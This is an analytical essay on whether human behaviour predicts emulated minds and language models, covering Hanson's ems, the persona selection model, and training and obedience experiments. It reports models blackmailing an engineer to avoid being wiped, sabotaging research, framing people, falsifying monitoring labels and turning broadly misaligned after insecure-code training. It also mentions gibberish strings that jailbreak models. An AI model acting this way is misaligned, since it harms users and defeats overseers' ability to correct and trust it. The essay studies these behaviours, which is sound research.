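Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that does one short task and then ends. He compares its end to forgetting part of a day. Someone who drinks too much at a party may remember none of it the next morning, but nobody thinks that a person has died. On this view, a spur's last hour is lost in the same way, and the original carries on.

Medical sedation is a more orderly precedent than drunkenness. Patients given midazolam before an endoscopy often talk and follow instructions during the procedure, then remember nothing about it. They agree to this in advance and seldom regard it as a kind of death, which supports the forecast that some people would agree to have spurs made of them.

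Sedation is weaker evidence about how the spur would feel at the end. The sedated patient expects to wake up, whereas the spur knows that the original will continue without anything the spur has learned or felt since the copying. That is more like dying and leaving a twin behind. People are also poor at predicting how they will feel in a different state. In one experiment, exercise changed how much people thought thirst would trouble lost hikers. Someone who willingly agreed to deletion before being copied might therefore object to it soon afterwards, as the spur.

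The two comparisons lead to different forecasts. Firms could ask for volunteers if the end of a spur feels like forgetting, but if it feels like death, they would also have to stop spurs from begging, stalling or hiding. Scott Alexander's original review of *The Age of Em*, *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), points out that the philosophical answer hardly matters to the economy, because some ems will see deletion as forgetting and firms will copy those.

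A firm could also find out by running a spur and watching what it did at the end. Another spur started from the same saved state and given the same task would probably do the same, so the firm would no longer need the human analogy. The test would be less informative if the task varied. A spur that had just found an error in the firm's accounts, or had fallen in love with a colleague, might want to continue even though a hundred earlier spurs had not.

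### Restarting from a rested state

A firm could save an em after a good night's sleep and restart it from that state whenever it tired. Alexander's example is a surgeon who performs several operations a day and doesn't need to remember one to do the next. When the em gets tired, it finishes its current operation, and the firm deletes it and starts the rested copy again.

Figures in *The Age of Em* allow a rough estimate of the gain. Hanson says mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so after an hour a worker is 6% below their best and needs a six-minute break. With these breaks, an em on Hanson's twelve-hour day would do about 10.6 hours' worth of fully rested work. Restarting the em every hour around the clock would get about 23.3 hours' worth from the same hardware, or 2.2 times as much. Most of this gain would come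 from eliminating sleep and leisure. Shulman expects productivity on short tasks to rise severalfold, because a firm could save the em at its very best and not just when rested.

Human evidence is unusually useful for predicting how a restarted em would behave, because everyone has seen rested people in their first hour of work. A forecaster can be more confident about such an em than about one in the twelfth hour of its day. Restarting would make the willingness to work an eighty-hour week irrelevant for many jobs, since no copy would experience one.

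The resemblance ends when a job takes longer than a copy lasts. The nearest human case is a change of shift, when one worker tells the next what has happened. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals taught junior doctors a structured way of handing over patients, so ordinary handovers had probably been causing harm. Hourly restarts would mean 24 handovers a day. A copy would at least know exactly what its successor remembered, which no doctor does. Shulman suggests saving a new state once the em has learned what it needs, but by then the em may be tired from learning.

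In another of Alexander's examples, a firm keeps one em always on holiday. Every morning it makes a thousand copies of that em, works them for a day and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of leisure, although 99.9% of the ems are working at any moment. Jessica de Bloom and colleagues found in 2009 that holidays make people feel slightly better, but that the effect wears off within a few weeks of returning to work. A copy that lasts a day would be deleted before then. But it would know that it was going to be deleted and that only the original em would have more holidays, and no human has been in that situation.

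### Faster and slower minds

Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. On the podcast Future Thinkers, he said that an em would want to learn a job and practise it for a century or more before changes in the world made its skills useless. At that speed, an em would experience a century in about five weeks of ordinary time.

Speed alone should not change how an em behaves. If its colleagues and virtual surroundings run at the same rate, a day still feels like a day, and evidence from human offices applies just as well. That evidence is harder to apply when minds running at different speeds interact. If a human takes one minute to answer a question, an em running a thousand times faster experiences a wait of nearly 17 hours.

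Colonial governors waited months for letters from home, and in the meantime they made many decisions that their superiors would have preferred to make. Participants in Milgram's experiments were also less obedient when they received orders by telephone. Both cases suggest that slow humans would find it hard to control fast ems in any detail. But governors and their superiors aged at the same rate, whereas an em might train, work and retire within weeks of a human giving it an order.

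Long careers also take ems beyond human experience. The oldest person on record lived to 122, and Hanson guesses that a mind becomes fragile and slow to learn after a subjective century or two. Studies of old people cannot settle this, because their brain cells have aged while their memories and habits accumulated. An em would still accumulate habits even if its simulated cells did not age.

### Edited minds

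All of these forecasts depend on the em still responding as its original would, and a tweak can change how it responds. A forecaster can still study docile people to predict the behaviour of ems copied only from docile people. But if a firm edits an emulated accountant so that she no longer minds a twelfth hour of work, there may be no human with a similar mind to study.

Testing tweaks one at a time would not be enough, because two that are harmless separately could be disastrous together, as some medicines are. The 1,000 or so tweaks that Hanson imagines would make about 500,000 possible pairs.

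Drugs, injuries and intensive meditation provide some evidence of how far a mind can change and still work. Alexander notes that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, one of the changes that Hanson thinks em firms might want. Alexander also expects firms to use the equivalent of stimulants such as Adderall, without the harm to the body and perhaps in only one part of the brain.

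Stimulants may disappoint the firms. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave three such drugs to healthy volunteers, who had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. The drugs made people try harder, but the quality of their effort fell. Drugs that act on motivation can also have unwanted effects. In a 2010 survey of people with Parkinson's disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping or similar behaviour in 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, which imitate a chemical involved in reward, and in 7% of those not taking them.

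Brain injuries show that some abilities are separable. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new memories after an operation in 1953. As Slashdot's *The Unforgettable Amnesiac* recounts, the psychologist Brenda Milner showed in 1962 that part of his memory was intact, which suggested that the brain has at least two memory systems. Other abilities depend on each other. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who felt very little emotion after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort his papers, and he lost his job. His case suggests that emotion helps people make decisions and doesn't only distract them.

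Meditation can change healthy people too. In 2017, Jared Lindahl, Willoughby Britton and colleagues published interviews with 60 Western Buddhists who had experienced difficult or unexpected effects. Some had lost their sense of being a separate self, or felt much less emotion. A few of these changes were welcome, but others made it hard to work for months or years. The researchers looked for people with difficulties, so the interviews don't measure how common such outcomes are.

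These cases suggest that a mind can survive a large change in one respect, but the side effects are hard to predict. Shulman expects most experimental edits to leave an em impaired or mentally ill. He points out that a firm could delete the failures and try again, which doctors cannot do with patients. Human experience may therefore give a fair estimate of how often edits would fail, but little idea of the best edit a firm would eventually find.

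### Whether competition would remove what is human

Alexander worries about where this search would lead. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces all its staff with machines because they are cheaper. Eventually banks run by algorithms own the company, and its customers are other companies like it. The economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

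Alexander sees ems as an early stage of this process, since they have already lost their bodies and the ordinary way of having children. Competition might next remove sexual desire, then leisure, and then the capacity to be distracted. Finally, employers might control the reward centres of their workers' brains, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. He doubts that it would mean much to call such workers conscious. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that Alexander and Caplan both believe competition tends towards hell unless something like strong moral feeling holds it back.

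Each of Alexander's steps is possible, but firms would take them only if the reduced worker produced more. Elliot's case and the stimulant experiment suggest it would not in jobs that need judgment. A worker controlled through the reward centre would also want only the next reward, and so would do whatever the boss measures and neglect everything else, much as people on badly designed bonuses do. Alexander's forecast is more convincing for simple tasks that are easy to check.

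In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson gives reasons to think that minds like ours could remain competitive. Human minds now run on brains, which hardly improve, while other software runs on hardware that has improved rapidly. Once both run on the same machines, only the quality of the software matters. Human-like software would also fit existing languages, firms, laws and governments, because people built these around human minds. Critics say that it has biases, scales badly and is hard to understand or modify. Hanson replies that the same is true of most familiar software.

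In two Twitter polls in 2017, Hanson found that only about a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software that already existed. Most expected entirely new kinds to appear and win. Hanson thinks this reflects a general belief in change rather than any particular weakness of human minds. He adds that a new kind of software would start at a disadvantage because nobody would have adapted other systems to it yet.

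That last argument now looks weaker. Language models, which were hardly used in 2017, avoided much of the disadvantage Hanson described by learning from human writing, which let them use the languages and documents people had made for one another.

One reader of Hanson's post doubted that ems would remain human even if they stayed competitive, arguing that if computing power is scarce, a firm gains by removing any mental circuit that a job doesn't need. An em on a help line could do without the capacity to take offence, and a programmer without the desire for glory. Another reader answered that cells kept most of their machinery when they joined into larger organisms, and often put it to new uses.

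How many human traits a firm could remove from an em depends on how much the circuits behind them overlap with those behind other abilities. Hanson told Scientific American that ems would inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", and would keep even those that no longer served a purpose. Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories but kept his intelligence, while Elliot's loss of emotion also impaired his ability to make decisions. Firms could probably remove a few human traits early on, but would need to understand the brain much better to remove the rest.

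### Forecasting from the parts

A forecaster can break an unprecedented situation into parts and look for a human precedent for each. Suppose a firm restarts a digital accountant from a rested state, has her divide an hour of work with forty copies of herself, and then deletes them all. People have often done an hour of accounts after a good night's sleep, and twins and close colleagues are a reasonable guide to how the copies would share the work. Sedation and self-sacrifice resemble the deletion only loosely.

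The forecast becomes less reliable with each part that lacks a good precedent. The forecaster might be 95% sure that the accountant would do the work well, 80% sure that the copies would share it smoothly and 50% sure that they would accept deletion. If these outcomes are independent, the whole plan has a 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 38%, chance of success. A forecast that depends only on the accounts is still 95% likely to be right. The parts may also affect one another, since forty copies who might each have accepted deletion alone could talk one another out of it.

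If the firm had also edited the accountant, there would be no human precedent for the edit. To learn how the edited copies behave, someone would have to run them and observe them, as researchers already do with groups of AI agents.

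## Language models trained on human writing

Language models often respond much as people would. For example, some sound frustrated when they get stuck on a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. But a language model is not a copy of any person, and its artificial neurons and training have little in common with a human brain and upbringing. Whether findings about humans apply to language models therefore depends on where the likeness comes from and how far it extends.

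### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a detailed explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and say the ideas are not original to them.

Their account begins with pre-training, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. Continuing a story well requires keeping track of what its characters believe and want. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pre-trained continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. It could hardly do this reliably without some representation of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Pre-training therefore produces something like an author who can write many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional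 villains and the robots in films.

On this account, the later training on conversations, called post-training, mostly narrows down which character the network writes as the Assistant. The pre-trained network assigns a probability to each kind of character the Assistant might be. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowers that of the others. Post-training can also teach new skills, such as the format for using a software tool, but the network learns them as things the Assistant can do.

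If post-training changed only the mix of characters, it would resemble an em firm choosing whom to copy. Each kind of character would still respond as it does in human writing, so a forecaster could use the transport formula. But the source population would be characters in text, not people. Novelists seldom mention that a character is tired unless it matters to the plot, and many characters don't correspond to anyone who has ever lived.

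### Why it might be valid to treat the Assistant as a person

Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the network as a whole, but reasonable to attribute them to a character it writes, just as a reader can discuss what a character in a novel wants. They also argue that people can reason about the Assistant as if it were human.

To write the Assistant's responses, the network needs a psychological model of the Assistant, with traits, preferences and beliefs that fit together roughly as a person's do. So if the Assistant objects to answering harmful requests, a forecaster can expect it to object to being retrained to answer them, as a principled person would.

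Second, the same reasoning helps to predict how training will change the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would give an answer, whereas developers usually ask whether it is the answer they want. Suppose a company wants its Assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the Assistant to say that it has no instructions, or to say that it cannot disclose them. Both answers keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, so training on it might produce a character who lies about other things too. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a boy, who learns to bully if his parents praise him for bullying, but learns to act if they praise him for playing a bully in the school play.

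### Evidence from retraining

The second reason is easier to test, because researchers can retrain a model on something narrow and see what else changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. The models then sometimes said they wanted to harm people or take over the world, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. A possible explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that somebody who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

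To illustrate how the updating would work, suppose the Assistant could be one of three kinds of programmer, and the network is trained on examples in which the Assistant adds a flaw nobody asked for.

| Kind of Assistant | Probability before training | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
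| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

Real models change far less than this, and most of their answers remain harmless. The example also shows why reframing the task helps. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, all three kinds of programmer would write it, so the code is not evidence of malice and the probabilities don't change. When researchers added such requests to the training examples, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models learned to write the same insecure code without becoming broadly malicious.

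A reader of the post objected that the hypothesis could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are merely careless, so if the models had not turned malicious, its supporters could have said they had expected this. In the example above, if careless programmers added the flaw as often as malicious ones, the probability of malice would level off at about 10%, however many examples the network was given.

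One of the three researchers replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of them included an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. He added that the hypothesis requires only that malice become more common, for example by rising from 1% to 10%. The reply is fair, but it means that the hypothesis can predict the direction of the change but not its size, unless somebody first measures how often each kind of person writes such code.

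In another of Betley's experiments, models that had learned to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, and one said that the United States had 38 states. This result is harder to explain away because, as the objector conceded, few people today use such names for fun. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that a model could pick up a trait from descriptions alone. They trained it on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

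Models also describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining the craving for sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Developers intend some human-like behaviour, however. According to Anthropic's summary *The persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Warmth is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the promise to deliver goods in person, which no developer would have wanted.

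However, the characters a network draws on need not be human. When researchers started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips, the standard example in stories and essays about an AI that destroys the world. The network models the Assistant as an AI, and until recently most writing about how AIs behave was fiction. A forecaster may therefore sometimes predict more accurately by asking what a robot in a film would do than by asking what a person would do.

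### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for characters in a network's internal activity. They break the activity into components called features and infer what each might represent from the texts that activate it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about people facing one. A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active both when somebody threatens to shut the Assistant down and in descriptions of people panicking.

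Such overlaps could be coincidences, so experiments that change a feature are more informative. Miles Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow retraining, and found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. Strengthening this feature made models misbehave more, and suppressing it made them misbehave less. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests the retraining brought out a kind of character the model had already learned.

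Christina Lu and colleagues found what they call the Assistant axis, a direction in a network's activity that runs from the Assistant at one end to very different characters at the other. Helpful human professionals lie close to the Assistant. When the researchers pushed a model away from the Assistant, it responded as if it were not an AI. Emotional conversations could also cause this drift without intervention. Models that had only been pre-trained already had the axis, so post-training did not create it.

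Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret, in which case they will be overrepresented among the features researchers find. The method also has more general problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same AI and got different features, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on text unrelated to religion. Wang and Lu's experiments are less affected by these problems because they changed the models' behaviour.

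Even a feature that matches a human emotion may not work as the emotion does in a person. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that strengthening them changed the model's behaviour. But these directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, whether it belonged to the Assistant, the user or a character in a story, rather than a lasting mood. An accountant who has had a bad morning may be short with people all afternoon, but these results give no reason to expect the same of a language model.

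### Mistakes that people do not make

Language models have also made errors that are hard to imagine from a person with the same abilities. Some models that were good at advanced mathematics said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

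Marks and colleagues argue that these cases are compatible with their hypothesis, because an author's limitations affect the characters. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The line would count against their view only if it served some purpose unrelated to the character. They think the network miscounted letters because it could not count them, and contradicted itself about 3 + 5 because it had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it says no to simple questions that look like tricks. They compare the gibberish strings to getting a novelist drunk.

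Each explanation is plausible, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute. If every human-like action supports it, and every inhuman one is a failed attempt at writing a human-like character, no behaviour could count against it. The objector who raised the problem of insecure code asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which would help. Researchers could also test the explanations. Errors due to a lack of ability should become rarer as models improve. Haiku's mistake cannot be due to a lack of ability, since its reasoning contained the right answer. But if the network was responding to a possible trick, the mistake should disappear once the conversation rules one out.

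A different reader doubted that language models are as similar to humans as they seem. Unlike a human programmer, a language model can write a whole file of code in one pass without getting tired or bored, and it starts its next session remembering nothing unless somebody has left it notes. The reader guessed that a model trained on the writing of aliens would have more in common with our language models than our models have with us. Someone replied that a model trained on Klingon writing could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. Both could be right about different kinds of behaviour. What a model says about a dilemma depends heavily on its training text, whereas its memory and stamina depend on how it runs. Human behaviour is therefore a much safer guide to a model's opinions than to its memory or stamina.

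### What else might drive behaviour

Even if the Assistant is much like a person, something else in the network might also affect what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this without committing to one.

| View | What might act besides the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing with goals of its own; the network runs the character as a computer runs a program | Yes |
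| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | The direction of the story, which might have a helpful character turn bad | No |
| Shoggoth | An agent with alien goals, which plays the Assistant when it suits them | No |

The shoggoth is a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and people who hold this view often draw it wearing a small smiling mask.

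A router, which switches a model between characters, could easily mislead a forecaster. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might portray a character who knows the results and lies about them, or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. The answers would be the same. An observer who treated the model as one person might conclude that it was a liar and expect it to lie about other things, even if the answers came from the character who didn't know.

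The shoggoth is worth taking seriously because neural networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human through trial and error, without human examples. Training by reward can therefore create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. Marks and colleagues reply that post-training starts with a network that can already write characters who pursue goals, and that adapting one of these characters is simpler than building a new agent alongside them. Evolution similarly made wings and flippers by reshaping the same forelimb bones.

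This argument weakens as post-training grows, and researchers disagree about how much post-training already adds. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption systems, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities they already have. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues say they did not find their hypothesis a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but this is an impression, not a measurement. One reader proposed that heavy training might keep the Assistant in charge but gradually distort it until it resembled no character in the training text, in which case the human analogy would fail even without a shoggoth.

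An experiment with coin flips shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which is among Claude's most preferred tasks, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which is among its least preferred. The message stopped just before the user reported the result, and the model had to continue it, writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's.

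The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, which is 99% heads if other continuations are excluded. The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapping heads and tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the version with only pre-training usually put the chance of each result near 50%.

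Post-training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. On the narrative view, it has learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, including the user. Dumas, a researcher who discussed the result on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the persona may steer the text even outside its own turn. He compares this to stories by pre-trained models in which a character writes in a magic book and declares that the words will shape the plot. The words do shape it, because the network takes them as input when it writes the next part.

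No human experiment closely resembles this one, because people who hope a coin will land in their favour do not also write the report of how it landed.

### The case for alien drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend something close to the shoggoth view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to produce strange drives that merely look human in familiar conditions. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructed their argument roughly as follows:

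1. Current methods of training produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour.
2. What an AI with such drives wants most is a world that humans would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, they will lose everything they value.

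The first step matters most for the human analogy. It is more specific than the argument from the size of the space of possible minds, because it concerns what a particular training method produces. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. Selection produced people who enjoy sex and sweet, fatty food, and who later invented condoms and ice cream, rather than people who care above all about leaving descendants. For most of history nobody could have seen the difference, because these drives led to the favoured behaviour until new technology gave people other options. Likewise, a model that behaves like a considerate person in training might stop doing so once it can do things that were impossible during training.

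Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is not sure the first step is right. Our ancestors could not have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model learns human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training. Later training can build on these concepts, which makes honesty easier to instil but does not guarantee it. Carlsmith also thinks good behaviour has carried over to new situations better than one would expect if the alien view were right. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing a task. He complains that pessimists treat each alarming incident as evidence for their view but do not count the many occasions when nothing goes wrong.

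Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange to anyone who fully understood them. Some of the private reasoning that researchers have published gave him the impression of an alien mind. He mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what would follow. They argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, and will therefore always have a use for more resources. If an AI had 50 unrelated drives and each had a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Carlsmith answers that other motives, such as an aversion to deceiving people, could outweigh such a drive.

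Those other motives would not have to be exactly human. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI might still refuse to lie whenever it mattered, just as two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice. He compares this to programs that recognise cats in photographs. Researchers can fool them with altered images that would fool no human, so the programs must work differently from human vision, but they still identify most new photographs of cats correctly.

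Carlsmith gives good reasons to think that an alien AI might be safe, but he accepts that strange motives would make its behaviour harder to predict. If the AI valued "schmonesty", which is similar to honesty but not identical, a forecaster who assumed that it valued honesty would be right until the two differed, and would have no way of knowing in advance when that would happen. Ordinary conversations cannot show whether a model has human-like motives or strange ones that match them, because both lead to the same behaviour there. Situations that differ from the model's training provide better evidence.

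### Whether trained character carries over

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, in three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging a rival's research and framing someone for a crime.

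| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

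In the training shown in the last row, the AI only gave people thoughtful advice, such as how to settle a copyright dispute, and never faced a temptation or used a tool. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Training on the test-like dilemmas had not reliably improved conduct more broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received that training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

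One would expect roughly the same of a person. Somebody who has thought carefully about why blackmail is wrong, and can explain it to a friend, is more likely to behave well in a new situation than somebody who has memorised a list of forbidden acts. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

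Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this text was aimed at the situations in the tests, but a large, well-constructed set cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected the constitution documents to work, partly because they thought models fall back on characters from pre-training when later training does not cover a situation. The result is therefore better evidence for the persona selection model than if they had explained it only afterwards.

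Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described four cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. These individual cases do not show how often models behave like this, and they do not contradict the experiments on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models, and say they cannot rule out that Claude would do harm in situations their tests miss. Even in their experiments, the most obvious method, training on similar dilemmas, generalised poorly.

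People, like models, can fail to generalise good behaviour from one situation to another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one situation was only weakly related to their honesty in another. But people and models seem to be inconsistent in different ways. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier alignment training consisted almost entirely of conversations, which had been enough for models that only chatted but not for models that used tools. A person who had learned in conversation that blackmail is wrong would not need separate training to apply that lesson when using email.

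When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one of the dilemmas a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often. This makes sense if the name helps determine which character the network writes, but few people would become more willing to sabotage a colleague's work because someone called them by the wrong name. The models also answered questions about values somewhat differently when asked "what does Claude think" rather than "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, although it had a blackmail rate of zero.

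## Experiments that test language models against human patterns

A misconduct test shows how a model behaves, but it tests the human analogy only if it checks a prediction based on a finding about people. The prediction is a hit if models respond in the same direction as people and to a broadly similar degree, a partial hit if the degree is very different or only some models respond, and a miss if the effect is absent or reversed.

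### Repetitive work and unfair pay

Tedious jobs under arbitrary bosses have often turned workers against the system that employs them. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether language models react the same way, using 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each model that it was Worker C in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document under strict rules. In half the sessions, the manager gave clear feedback and soon accepted the work. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied whether the manager was respectful or curt, whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced, and whether pay was equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip or tilted towards a human-operated system.

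Afterwards the models answered a political questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, by about 2% to 5% of the scale. For instance, they were more inclined to agree that society needs radical restructuring. Repetitive work also raised support for redistribution and trade unions in Sonnet, which had the least progressive views to begin with, but not in the other two models.

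The largest effect, in Sonnet, was d = −0.6, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Psychologists would usually call that medium to large, but it may look large partly because Sonnet's answers varied so little between sessions. A shift of 5% on a six-point range is 0.3 points, so if Sonnet's answers moved that far, their standard deviation was only about 0.5. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, the same shift would give d = −0.25.

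The prediction about repetitive work was therefore partly right. The predictions about pay and the manager's treatment of the model were wrong, since neither made a large difference. In 2018, Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani reported that unequal pay among Indian factory workers cut attendance by 18 percentage points, although the effect mostly disappeared when workers could see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. A model has nothing to spend its credits on and cannot stay at home, so it lacks some of the reasons people have to care about pay and treatment.

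In a follow-up of 320 sessions, models wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but one included the advice to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New instances that read notes from the repetitive jobs shifted in the same direction on average, even though they did only the easy version of the work.

Hall and colleagues accept that the models may have been playing a role. According to the persona selection model, a pointless task under an arbitrary manager would prompt a model to write as a frustrated worker. A commenter on *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* argued that the models had recognised this pattern and completed it, whereas human grievances persist because people have material interests and depend on their jobs. If so, a model's discontent should fade once the scene changes, unless a note brings the scene back. Some of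 the models also showed in their writing that they knew they were in a study, and they may have given the answers the study seemed to call for.

The experiment measured what models said but did not test whether those that expressed discontent worked less carefully. Even in people, attitudes don't reliably predict behaviour. In a 1995 review of 88 studies, Stephen Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. Hall and colleagues plan to look for shirking and sabotage next.

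### Obedience to an experimenter

Obedience experiments measure what a model does, at least inside a simulation. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), by Gati Aher and colleagues, describes an early repeat of Milgram's study with a model from the GPT-3 era. In it, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the highest voltage, compared with 65% of Milgram's men. The difference could easily be chance, so the human result predicted the model's behaviour. However, the model's training data probably included accounts of Milgram's study, and the model predated most modern safety training.

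Newer models have given conflicting results. Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa said in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* that his team ran the experiment 80 times on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79% of the runs, the model continued to 450 volts. When asked later, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. But when a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. That instruction overrode a refusal no person could give, so the 79% is better evidence of how the models enact human characters than of how the Assistant behaves.

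In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open-source models. The shock machine had 12 buttons, and the experimenter answered refusals with up to five increasingly insistent phrases. In the version closest to Milgram's, models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs, or 20%. Three models accounted for 63 of those runs and pressed it 70% of the time, close to the 65% of men who obeyed fully in Milgram's experiment. The other eight pressed it in only 2 of 240 runs. Milgram's result was therefore a good predictor for three of the models and a bad one for the rest.

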